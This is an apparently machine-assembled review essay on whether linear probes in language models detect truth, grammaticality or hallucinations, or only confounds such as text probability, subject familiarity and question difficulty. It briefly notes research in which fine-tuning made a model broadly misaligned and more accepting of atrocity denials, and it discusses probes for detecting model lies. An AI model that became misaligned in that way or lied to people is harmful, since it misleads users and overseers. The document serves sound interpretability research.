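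If truth probes detected only predictability, probes trained to separate probable from improbable text should separate true from false statements just as well. Those probes were accurate on plain translations but did worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models linearly represent something relevant to truth beyond the plausibility of text.

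That conclusion about what the models represent is reasonable, but a given truth probe could still mix truth with probability. The test sets all consist of true and false statements, so the probability probes were tested on truth, but the truth probes were not tested on "likely" text. Testing them on such text would be a proper negative control, because a valid truth probe should score probable and improbable endings about the same, while one that also reads probability would score them differently.

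The dataset also varies only one token, which suits the city statements because their true and false versions differ only in the country at the end. In more varied statements, an improbable word can come anywhere, or the whole sentence can be slightly odd. A fuller control would vary the plausibility of entire sentences, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) does for grammar probes.

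Token frequency is another problem, because the most probable next token is often a very common one, such as "the" or a comma, and the 100th most probable is usually rarer. A probe could therefore separate the two kinds of ending partly by frequency, and its failure on truth data would be weaker evidence about predictability. Frequency and predictability are hard to separate in practice. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give a higher probability to a possible event than to an impossible one. The models did so more reliably when the word that made the event possible was common, and less reliably when the word that made it impossible was common. Typical words and words related to the context had similar effects.

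### Pushing the model's verdict along each direction

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the models use these directions. They showed a model two translations labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third for it to label. While the model processed the third, they added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the statement, or subtracted it. They scaled the direction so that adding it would raise the probe's score for the average negative example to its score for the average positive one.

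Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over a set of statements. The effect of pushing false statements towards "true" is

effect = (D for false statements after the push − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. If D is −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a push that raises D for false statements to 0.25 has an effect of 0.85. The formula for pushing true statements towards "false" swaps the two groups.

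| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, mass-mean | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than", mass-mean | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| "Likely", mass-mean | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |
| "Likely", logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |

The mass-mean direction for "likely" moved the 13B model's verdict most of the way from FALSE to TRUE, though it should have had little effect if the verdict depended only on truth. It was weaker than the best truth direction but stronger than the number-comparison direction, even though probes trained on number comparisons classify the translations almost perfectly. On the 70B model, it did about as well as the number-comparison direction at turning false into true, but much worse at turning true into false.

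Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and probability are strongly correlated in the translations dataset, the only one they used for these interventions. This explanation is plausible because both labelled examples in the prompt fit the rule "probable means true", so a model could judge statements partly by how probable they are. But Marks and Tegmark also list the result as an open question, since the same probes classify true and false statements poorly in general.

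The next step is to repeat the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation between truth and probability is −.89. A truth direction should still push the model's verdicts towards TRUE. If the "likely" direction works only because probable translations tend to be true, its effect should shrink or reverse.

The scaling may also explain some of the difference between the two "likely" directions. The mass-mean push covers the whole distance between the class averages. A push along any other direction covers only the part of that distance that lies along it, so the logistic regression push is shorter. The comparison includes no random direction of the same length, which would show how far an arbitrary push of that size moves the verdict.

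### True, or commonly believed?

Neither control separates truth from common belief. People who believe a statement generally disbelieve its negation, so a probe for common belief would also pass negation tests. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" is true and commonly believed, while its negation is false and commonly disbelieved. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot distinguish truth from common belief.

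Levinstein and Herrmann list many properties that a probe could track instead of truth, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to verify online" and "true or asserted in textbooks". They argue that better data can rule out some of these but not all, because researchers need statements that the model is in a position to know and that they can label with confidence, and these are mostly uncontroversial. Wrong labels make the problem worse. Azaria and Mitchell's data, for example, includes the statement that humans have five senses among its scientific facts and labels it true, though it is a common belief that is not clearly true. A probe that tracks common belief would score higher on that item than one that tracks truth.

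Unsupervised training doesn't avoid the problem either. Contrast-consistent search, a method that needs no truth labels, looks for a probe whose scores for a statement and its negation add up to 1. But for any property P, such as being commonly believed, the probability that a statement is true and has P and the probability that it is false or lacks P also add up to 1. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the method's probes usually learned to detect the word "not" instead of truth. At one layer, they gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, and their accuracy on truth was 57%.

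A crossed design would add common misconceptions and little-known truths to the usual statements. It is difficult to build because the model may have learned the misconception or never learned the obscure fact, which would make a low score ambiguous. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore distinguishes a dataset's labels from how the model itself classifies statements as "true", "false" or "neither".

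Truth probes may also read the model's own belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probe scores predicted whether a model would retract an answer, and the paper suggests that such probes may capture the model's belief rather than truth. This would help with detecting lies, since a lie departs from what the speaker believes, but it would be a drawback for catching honest mistakes.

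Schouten and colleagues accept that they cannot distinguish a model's beliefs from commonly held ones. They also found that probe scores for a statement often change when an unrelated sentence or a string of random characters comes before it, although such text should affect neither whether the statement is true nor whether it is commonly believed.

### Early layers, harder statements and borrowed beliefs

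Later research found that the negation problem depends on the layer. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that models represent truth with one direction that works for both affirmative and negated statements and another that reverses between them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tracked both directions through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on affirmative city statements is almost perfect on new affirmative statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC is close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning it ranks nearly every false statement above the true ones, and it recovers only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the reversing direction explains about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. By layer 12 the two explain equal shares, and after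 that the general direction dominates.

Someone who probed only layer 7 with affirmative statements would think they had a nearly perfect truth probe. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in Llama-2-13B, and suggested that the early layers represent something like "close association", as between Beijing and China, which is very close to predictability.

Small models show the same reversal. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, fitted a direction to affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and got an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones. A direction that averaged over both kinds reached 0.954 on the negated ones. Vicidomini therefore avoided "not" in the main experiments and used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". This removes negation but reintroduces a difference in predictability, since the true statement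 will usually be the more probable one.

The pairs do control for the identity of the last word. Vicidomini read the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences, so the direction's AUROC before the first layer was exactly 0.5. Without the full stop, it averaged 0.534 across six models because the final words differed.

Poulis and colleagues also tried statements that a model cannot simply have seen before. One task was to judge claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on this task had an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the same task. Probes trained on sums with one operation also did much worse on sums with two or three.

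A probe that read familiar associations would fail in this way, since few people have written down the answer to a random sum. But a probe that read truth would also fail if the model could not work out the answer, and Poulis and colleagues did not measure the models' own answers. They also note that the harder statements are longer, so they cannot rule out surface features. The counting result is more informative, because the 0.82 shows that the information is present in the activations and the probe trained on shorter lists misses most of it.

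Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, come closer to testing belief separately from truth. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and compared false statements the character would have accepted, such as the claim that a "luminiferous aether" carries light, with false statements the character would have rejected. Because both kinds are false, a difference between them on a truth probe cannot come from truth.

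On the probes, which were trained on Marks and Tegmark's data, playing a character lowered the truth scores of the once-believed statements less than those of the other falsehoods. This held for all 15 characters under both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. The absolute change was small. Fine-tuning raised the scores of the once-believed statements by 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one 1. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the model mostly plays the part without adopting the beliefs. By contrast, the scores of false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28 after fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned.

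The figures also imply that the once-believed statements scored about 0.38 before the fine-tuning, well above the average false statement. The model may be unsure about them, or the probe may be responding to how plausible they sound. Sturgeon and colleagues themselves warn that truth probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief, and that these statements are "plausible-sounding falsehoods". (A related problem arises when a prompt prescribes the model's answers, because a probe can then confuse truth with the prescribed answer, as *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) explains.)

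Probability could explain the role-play result too. When a model writes as Darwin, a statement about the aether becomes more probable than a falsehood Darwin would have rejected, so a probe that partly tracked probability would show the same difference. Sturgeon and colleagues answer the worry about confounds by noting that the direction separating the two kinds of falsehood is nearly perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). But scores along perpendicular directions can still be correlated if the activations vary along both together, and the direction they tested separates beliefs by era, not text by probability. Recording each statement's log probability with and without the character would show how much of the difference probability explains.

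## Grammaticality probes trained against sentence probability

Truth probes are hard to test against probability because the model may lack the relevant knowledge and improbable-sounding truths are hard to collect. Grammaticality largely avoids both problems. Language models write almost entirely grammatical text, so they must encode some knowledge of grammar, and linguists have built large benchmarks that include improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. But probability can still confound a grammaticality probe, since models usually give a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical version of it.

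### Why an improbable sentence can be grammatical

In 1957 the linguist Noam Chomsky gave the example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence nobody would expect to read. English speakers still recognise it as grammatical, but not the same words in reverse order.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the relationship with a simple model of how text arises. A writer has a message m and usually expresses it correctly, but makes a grammatical error with a small probability ε. Approximately,

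log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical version) = log P(m) + log ε + c

where c is roughly constant. In a minimal pair, which consists of two versions of a sentence that differ in one small respect, the message cancels out and the difference in probability reflects the error. Between unrelated sentences, the message can matter much more than the error. GPT-2, for example, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", since people rarely write about several moons.

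The two models that Hu and colleagues tested on English gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. But when the team pooled all the sentences and used probability to separate the grammatical from the ungrammatical, the AUROC never exceeded 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency.

Strange content can lower a sentence's probability at least as much as bad grammar does. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, started from sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". In all eight models they tested, the semantically odd endings ("cold laptops") lowered the probability more than the ungrammatical ones ("water cold") did. The strange endings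 ("cold tears") lowered it about as much as the ungrammatical ones in seven models and more in the eighth. A probe that read only probability would therefore mark strange but grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, so researchers can use such sentences to detect it.

### A control position just before the mistake

In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim trained mass-mean probes on the last layer of 25 models, from 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Many of their tests used BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 English minimal pairs, each set built around one kind of mistake. (*Decoding Probing* (2024) had already trained classifiers on activations from these pairs, layer by layer.)

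Before training, Li and Kim subtracted from each activation the average activation for the same token. Otherwise, a probe applied to the verb in "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump" could distinguish "like" from "likes" without using the rest of the sentence. After the subtraction, the probe receives only the difference between this "likes" and the average one. The subtraction does much less at the final full stop, which supplied the activations for the most important experiments, because it removes the identity of the full stop but not traces of the words before it.

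They trained each probe on 1,600 sentences and repeated this 100 times with different samples. A probe counted as successful if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. The 5-point minimum matters more than significance, since with 100 repetitions even a tiny difference can be significant.

For 40 of the BLiMP sets, annotations mark the word that makes the sentence ungrammatical. Li and Kim probed that word, the token before it and the final punctuation mark. They trained on each set and tested on all 40, which gave 1,600 combinations for each model and position. At the token before the mistake, both sentences are still grammatical, so a valid probe should detect no difference in grammaticality. Probes at this position scored from 2.62 points below to 1.65 points above the shuffled-label level. The 5-point threshold was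 based on this range, so the lack of "successful" probes at this position is not additional evidence.

The control could hardly fail on pairs such as "These dogs like" and "These dogs likes", because they are identical up to "dogs" and a model that processes text from left to right computes the same activation for both there. The control is more informative for pairs that already differ, such as "No dog has ever flown" and "Some dog has ever flown". The second sentence becomes ungrammatical only at "ever", but a probe that had learned to detect "some" could distinguish the two sentences too early, at "has".

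This control rules out cues earlier in the sentence but not probability, because the word that breaks the grammar is also the word with unexpectedly low probability.

Probes succeeded in all 25 models at positions from the mistake onwards. At the final punctuation mark, the share of combinations in which they succeeded ranged from 8% in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Excluding combinations that used the same grammatical phenomenon for training and testing lowered this share by only about 2 points on average, so the probes had not just learned one kind of mistake. Successful probes were not very accurate, however, averaging only 65% to 69% on English even in the five models with the strongest results.

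### Reversing the link between grammar and probability

Li and Kim tested the probability explanation directly by training probes on sentences from the extremes of the probability range. They drew these sentences from BLiMP and a similar benchmark, SCaMP, always leaving out the set they would test on. For comparison, they trained ordinary probes on sentences of any probability.

| | "Counter" training set | "Favour" training set |
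|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentences | From the least probable 20% | From the most probable 20% |
| Ungrammatical sentences | From the most probable 20% | From the least probable 20% |
| Prediction if probes read probability | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy stays the same or rises |
| Prediction if probes read grammaticality | Little change | Little change |
| Change in average accuracy, by model | −3.19 to +6.12 points | −2.61 to +1.53 points |

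A probe that reads only probability should do worse than chance after "counter" training, because it would learn that improbable sentences are grammatical and then apply this rule to test sentences where the opposite tends to be true. Li and Kim predicted instead that such a probe would fall to chance.

Results from Wang and colleagues suggest roughly how large this effect would be. On individual BLiMP sentences, average log probability per token had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.62. If log probabilities are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a rule based on them would be right about 56% to 59% of the time. If the rule were reversed, it would be right 41% to 44% of the time, a fall of more than 10 points. The largest fall Li and Kim observed was only 3.19 points. Probability may still contribute, since a fall of that size would be a fifth of the margin over chance for a probe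 with 66% accuracy. Li and Kim's figures are also averages for whole models, so accuracy on individual test sets may have fallen further.

The result is less certain for the smallest models, where some probes that succeeded after ordinary training failed after "counter" training. In the other models, nearly all such probes still succeeded. Neither explanation predicts the 6-point rise in one model, which suggests that the selected sentences also differed in other ways.

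One such difference may be length. Each added word lowers a sentence's total probability, so ranking by total probability puts mostly short sentences at the top. Perplexity corrects for length, but Li and Kim refer only to "string probability" and do not say whether they corrected for it. If they used the total, their "counter" set reversed the link with length more than the link with perplexity. Repeating the selection with the average log probability per token would settle this.

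### Grammaticality or acceptability?

Acceptability is how natural a sentence seems to a speaker. It depends on grammar, but also on plausibility and other features of the content. For example, "a glass of cold laptops" is grammatical but not very acceptable. A probe trained on grammatical mistakes might therefore detect anything that makes a sentence sound wrong.

A grammar probe may well align partly with the linear directions that models have for plausibility. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) found such directions by taking differences between average activations for sentences about probable, improbable, impossible and inconceivable events, such as chilling a drink with ice, snow, fire or "yesterday". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified new pairs of sentences at least as well as sentence probability did, and sometimes much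 better.

Li and Kim tested their probes on 26 datasets whose labels do not depend on grammar. These covered how plausible an event is, how easy a sentence is to picture and, using Marks and Tegmark's data, whether a statement is true. About 11% of the grammar probes succeeded on these datasets, and about 11% of probes trained on these datasets succeeded on grammar. By comparison, 56% of grammar probes succeeded on other grammatical datasets. This transfer between grammatical and non-grammatical datasets was concentrated in a few datasets, but it was well above the noise at the control position.

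SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version of each grammatical contrast, so grammaticality can be varied separately from plausibility. Every sentence in the implausible version has a verb that does not fit its subject or object, whether or not the grammar is correct. A probe that detects general acceptability rather than grammaticality should therefore reject them all. Probes trained on plausible sentences were on average only 1.06 points less accurate on implausible sentences than on plausible ones, and the largest gap for any model was 4.34 points. About 90% of the probes that succeeded on the plausible version also succeeded on the implausible one.

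A probe that responded to both grammar and plausibility could still pass this test. Implausibility would lower its score for every sentence in the set, and subtracting each set's average activations would cancel much of that shift. A harder test would mix plausible ungrammatical sentences with implausible grammatical ones, so that the more plausible sentences were the ungrammatical ones.

Li and Kim also removed the shared part of the direction itself. If θ is the grammar probe's direction and φ is a direction for a property such as plausibility, the adjusted probe is

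θ′ = θ − (θ·φ / ‖φ‖²) φ

which is at right angles to φ. They used either the average direction from all 26 datasets or the single direction most similar to the grammar probe. Neither made much difference to accuracy, except in some smaller models. Removing an average of 26 other grammar directions, by contrast, brought the probes down to chance, which shows that the method can remove a signal when the two directions share one.

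This is good evidence that grammaticality is more than general acceptability in these models. But the adjusted probe may still depend on plausibility, because scores along perpendicular directions can be correlated, and one direction may not capture everything about plausibility. Li and Kim conclude that their original probes combine both signals, with grammaticality dominant.

### A probe for log probability itself

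In May 2026, Wang and colleagues collected 50,000 sentences from news articles and books and damaged each one by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring tokens. They trained a logistic regression probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged versions. This training set does not remove the probability confound, because inserting a random word makes a sentence both ungrammatical and very improbable. The evidence on whether the probe reads grammaticality or only probability comes from its results on other datasets.

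On BLiMP, the probe's AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.79 across six models, compared with 0.58 to 0.62 for log probability. The probe also did better on two other English benchmarks. Log probability did better on some minimal pairs, such as those testing ellipsis, where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can fill in. It picked the grammatical version in 82% to 89% of the ellipsis pairs, compared with 71% to 78% for the probe.

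The most telling result comes from a Russian benchmark on which log probability had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.47 in the four models tested, so the grammatical sentences tended to be slightly less probable than the ungrammatical ones. The probe, trained only on English, still scored 0.58 to 0.65. A probe that read only probability should also have scored below 0.5. The benchmark thus mildly reverses the confound at test time, whereas Li and Kim reversed it in training.

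Wang and colleagues also applied the probe to pairs of grammatical sentences in which one is less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe distinguished the sentences in these pairs less well than log probability did, which they took as a sign that the probe is more specific to grammar. To pass a strict negative control, the probe would have to perform at chance, because both sentences in each pair are grammatical.

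Another piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. The rank correlation between the probe's score and log probability was 0.23 to 0.31 on BLiMP, which they consider only moderate. But some correlation is inevitable if both scores track grammaticality. If they had nothing else in common, then with equal numbers of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences the expected correlation would be

3 × (AUROC of the probe − 0.5) × (AUROC of log probability − 0.5)

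For the six models this gives about 0.07 to 0.08. The observed correlation is at least 2.5 times as large, so the two scores share something besides grammaticality. It could be probability itself, or something that affects both scores, such as plausibility or sentence structure.

One version of the regression that predicts average log probability from activations used only the last token of each sentence and the same layer as the grammar probe. It explained 51% to 68% of the variance, so the activations that the grammar probe read already contained linear information about sentence probability. This may be why adding log probability as an extra input didn't consistently improve the probe. The lack of improvement therefore doesn't show that the probe ignored probability.

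A test combining the two studies would remove the direction that predicts log probability from the grammar probe, as Li and Kim did for acceptability. If the probe remained accurate, linear information about probability could explain much less of its accuracy. Neither study reports this test.

It is less clear whether models use what these probes read. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared 32 models and found that the accuracy of probes for sentence structure does not explain how well a model does on BLiMP. Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used sparse autoencoders to split activations into components and looked among them for dedicated detectors of grammatical mistakes. They removed the components that were most active on ungrammatical sentences and measured how the models' probabilities changed. Removing a true detector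 should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences and leave that of grammatical ones unchanged.

Removing the autoencoder components usually changed the probability of both grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, the log probability rose by 0.26 for ungrammatical sentences and by 0.23 for grammatical ones. Across six models and 13 grammatical phenomena, only one phenomenon in one model met all of Hardy and Padó's criteria with statistical significance. They suggest that most of these components carry information about general fluency. They also note that the autoencoders may have failed to isolate the right components, or that the signal may be spread over several layers, in which case a linear probe on a whole activation could still partly detect it.

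## Hallucination probes, well-known subjects and output confidence

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model presents as fact. Truth probes classify statements that researchers wrote, whereas hallucination probes predict whether the model's own answer to a question is wrong. Many studies report that hallucination probes work, and some conclude that a model's activations show whether its answer is false.

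Two other explanations fit the same results. Models make more mistakes about obscure people than about famous ones, so a probe could score well by detecting how familiar the subject is. This is the frequency confound applied to the subject of a question instead of a single word. Models also tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so the probe could be detecting confidence, which anyone with access to the output probabilities can measure without a probe. If either explanation is right, the probe should miss confident mistakes about well-known subjects.

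### Errors with and without a learned association

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, which they revised in 2026, tested for this. Training text often mentions Barack Obama together with Chicago. A model may therefore complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", although Obama was born in Honolulu. Asked the same about Brenda Johnston, a person it knows nothing about, the model may answer "Portland", which is merely a plausible city. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago answer an associated hallucination and the Portland answer an unassociated one. (Their example of a correct answer based on the same association, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. Obama taught there, but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.)

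The actual dataset has 12,293 prompts asking for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. To classify the wrong answers, the team blocked attention from the person's name, so that information about the person could not reach the end of the prompt. They then measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If P is the original distribution over next tokens, Q the distribution after blocking and M the average of the two, the change is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

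JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The divergence is zero if blocking changes nothing. A wrong answer counts as associated if its divergence is above the average for correct answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

The team trained each detector to separate correct answers from one kind of error at a time. The AUROCs for LLaMA were:

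| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Wikipedia page views of the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

All five detectors work well on unassociated errors and poorly on associated ones. Page views, which contain no information about the model, score within 0.06 of the best probe on unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the answer is true. When little information about the person reaches the last token, the activation there mostly reflects the wording of the prompt. Activations for unassociated errors therefore resemble one another and are easy to recognise.

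Part of the contrast follows from how the team defined the groups. Every unassociated error has a below-average divergence, so a probe that estimated the name's influence on the output would find many of these errors without detecting whether answers are true. The same applies to associated errors, which all have above-average divergences. If the divergences of correct answers are spread evenly around their average, and those of associated errors resemble the upper half, ranking answers by divergence alone would give an AUROC of about 0.75. The probes' AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69 on associated errors is therefore weak evidence that they detect falsehood, even in that group. The page-view result doesn't have this problem, because the team didn't use page views in the labelling.

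### How a pooled test set hides the difference

Cheang and colleagues also divided the people into three groups by monthly page views. The lowest and highest groups had very different mixtures of answers:

| Page views | Correct | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| Highest group | 52% | 14% | 34% |

Suppose a test set has 100 people from each of these groups, and a probe detects only which group a person belongs to. It ranks all 52 correct answers about well-known people above all 95 errors about obscure ones. Its AUROC over the whole test set is 0.79, with ties counted as half. Within each group, the AUROC is exactly 0.5, because the probe gives everyone in the group the same score.

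Pooling also hides the failure on associated errors because there are fewer of them. For a given probe, the AUROC over all errors is a weighted average:

AUROC = w × AUROC on associated errors + (1 − w) × AUROC on unassociated errors

where w is the share of errors that are associated. In the LLaMA data w is 0.16, so scores of 0.69 and 0.93 combine to about 0.89. (This is approximate, because the two scores come from separately trained probes.) Anyone who saw only the 0.89 would think the probe was a good general detector of errors. Page views alone would score about 0.81.

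Associated errors make up about 1% of all errors in the lowest group and 29% in the highest. If people mostly ask about well-known subjects, a detector will therefore perform worse in use than on a test set full of obscure names. Cheang and colleagues recommend reporting the two kinds of error separately. Distinguishing them requires access to the model's attention, but anyone can at least report scores by page views.

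### Page views are a rough measure of training frequency

Page views count how often people look up a subject, not how often it appears in the training data. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared the two for OLMo, a model family with public training data. From random samples of people, places, organisations, artworks and products, they took the 200 of each type that appeared most often in the 7.4 trillion tokens of training text and the 200 that appeared least often. The rank correlations between page views and training frequency were:

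| | All five types | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent and rare together | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Frequent only | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Rare only | 0.10 | 0.00 |

Page views clearly separate famous people from obscure ones, but barely predict which obscure people appear more often in the training data. The sample leaves out the middle of the range, which probably raises the correlation for the two groups together, while the narrower range within each group lowers the correlations within groups. Matching people on page views is a looser control than matching single words on token frequency, because two people with equally few page views may still differ greatly in how often they appear in the training data.

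*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) provides the best evidence that probes detect more than popularity. It trained probes to separate real Polish people and cities from invented ones, using the last token of a question about each. In Polish-adapted models, the probes' scores tended to be higher for real entities with more page views, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. After accounting for page views and subject area, the scores still helped predict which answers would be wrong in both models for which the paper reports this test. The probes may have detected the model's knowledge of each entity, but they may also have picked up differences in training frequency that page views don't capture.

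Another comparison supports the link with training exposure. When developers trained two existing models further on Polish text, the correlation between probe score and page views rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in one and from 0.19 to 0.36 in the other. The names were the same before and after, so their spelling cannot explain the rise.

Familiarity can also affect a model's behaviour. When Brzezinka moved activations in Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction, the refusal rate varied between 24% and 100% for well-known entities, and between 73% and 0% for unknown ones. A familiarity probe may thus help decide when a model should decline to answer, even if it cannot detect whether an answer is true.

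### Question difficulty

A probe can also predict a model's errors by detecting which questions are hard. If the model is good at geography and bad at sport, a probe that detects only the topic can beat chance. The probe can also use the type of question, since a two-way choice is easier to guess than an open question.

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how far such clues go. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters, and trained a classifier on its output to predict whether LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly. The encoder has no access to LLaMA and is too small to know many facts. They compared it with a probe on LLaMA's own activations and with LLaMA's confidence in the first token of its answer. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, the AUROCs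 were:

| | Same topics in training and test | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoder, question only | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on LLaMA's activations | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA's confidence | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA's confidence when told to answer in one word | 0.69 | 0.73 |

When the training and test questions share topics, the probe's AUROC is 0.06 higher than the question-only classifier's, so most of the probe's apparent success could come from recognising the kind of question. On new topics, the probe's AUROC falls by 0.18, and a simple confidence score does slightly better than the probe.

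Seo and colleagues treat the gap between the probe and the question-only classifier as the contribution of the model's self-knowledge. But the gap grows from 0.06 to 0.13 when the topics differ, although LLaMA's self-knowledge has not increased. The gap can't be a fixed amount of self-knowledge, because the two sources of information overlap and scores have less room to rise near the top of the scale. The small encoder is also unlikely to recognise most obscure names, so its baseline mainly covers topic and question type, and familiarity remains a possible explanation for the gap.

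Even a classifier that only counts words can do well. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, probed Qwen2.5 models for whether ten sampled answers to a question would disagree in meaning. Such disagreement indicates inconsistency rather than error, but the same confound applies. They reported results for popular and unpopular subjects separately, and selected the earliest layer at which each probe worked reasonably well. In 9 of 11 combinations of model and factual question set, the probe at that layer did not beat a classifier trained on the words of the question.

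Probes on later layers did better. For popular subjects in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the word classifier scored 0.84, the early probe 0.80 and the best probe 0.88. Across all 11 combinations, the best probe scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher than the word classifier. These margins are probably too large, because Ghosh and colleagues picked the best of 21 depths using the same questions on which they report its score, about 100 per combination.

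The date of the facts can also be a confound. If a test set combines easy questions about old facts with questions about events after the model's training, the labels "correct" and "old" almost coincide. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) therefore added obscure questions about older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62% of well-known older questions correctly, 33% of obscure older ones and 20% of newer ones.

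Kazei compared each probe with the strongest of several baseline classifiers that used only the question's words, length, year, subject area and category. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe for correct answers scored 2.4 percentage points higher than the strongest baseline on all questions, 3.0 points higher on older ones and 2.5 points lower on obscure ones. All three differences are within the variation between test folds. The category is a demanding baseline because it indicates how hard the question should be.

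The result depends on the model, however. On PopQA and TriviaQA, two other sets of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the strongest baseline by 25 and 21 points. Most of this gain remained when Kazei left out the questions that Llama refused to answer. The probe for a larger Qwen model beat the baseline by only about 6 points on PopQA, so size does not explain the difference. When Kazei applied Llama's probe to a different question set without retraining, it kept about four fifths of its lead over always guessing the more common outcome. This suggests the probe did not merely learn the topics of one dataset. But a probe that read familiarity would also transfer between datasets, and word counts are a poor measure of which names are well known. Repeating the comparison within narrow bands of page views would show how much familiarity contributes.

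### Benchmarks that contain the answer

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) found that four of six hallucination benchmarks put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a score based only on the similarity of the words in the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98, so a probe with a similar AUROC there may be detecting only the wording.

On HaluBench, where models write their own answers, the same word score was at chance. Two supervised probes, including a version of Azaria and Mitchell's truth probe, still reached about 0.91 on Llama-3.3-70B. This is good evidence that hallucination probes can detect more than leaked answers. The probes could still be detecting question difficulty, which the word score doesn't measure because it only compares answers.

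On RAGTruth, none of the 22 methods scored above 0.57. An answer in that benchmark is wrong if it departs from a passage in the prompt, so knowing whether the subject is familiar should help little. The low scores therefore fit the familiarity explanation, although a probe for truth could also fail if the model did not detect the departure.

### Comparing probes with output confidence

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared probes directly with output confidence in April 2026. Seven models answered 500 trivia questions. The confidence score was the product of the answer's token probabilities, corrected for length, which makes it closely related to perplexity. It needs no training and no access to activations. Its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was higher than the probe's in all five models with at least 410 million parameters:

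| Model | Probe | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
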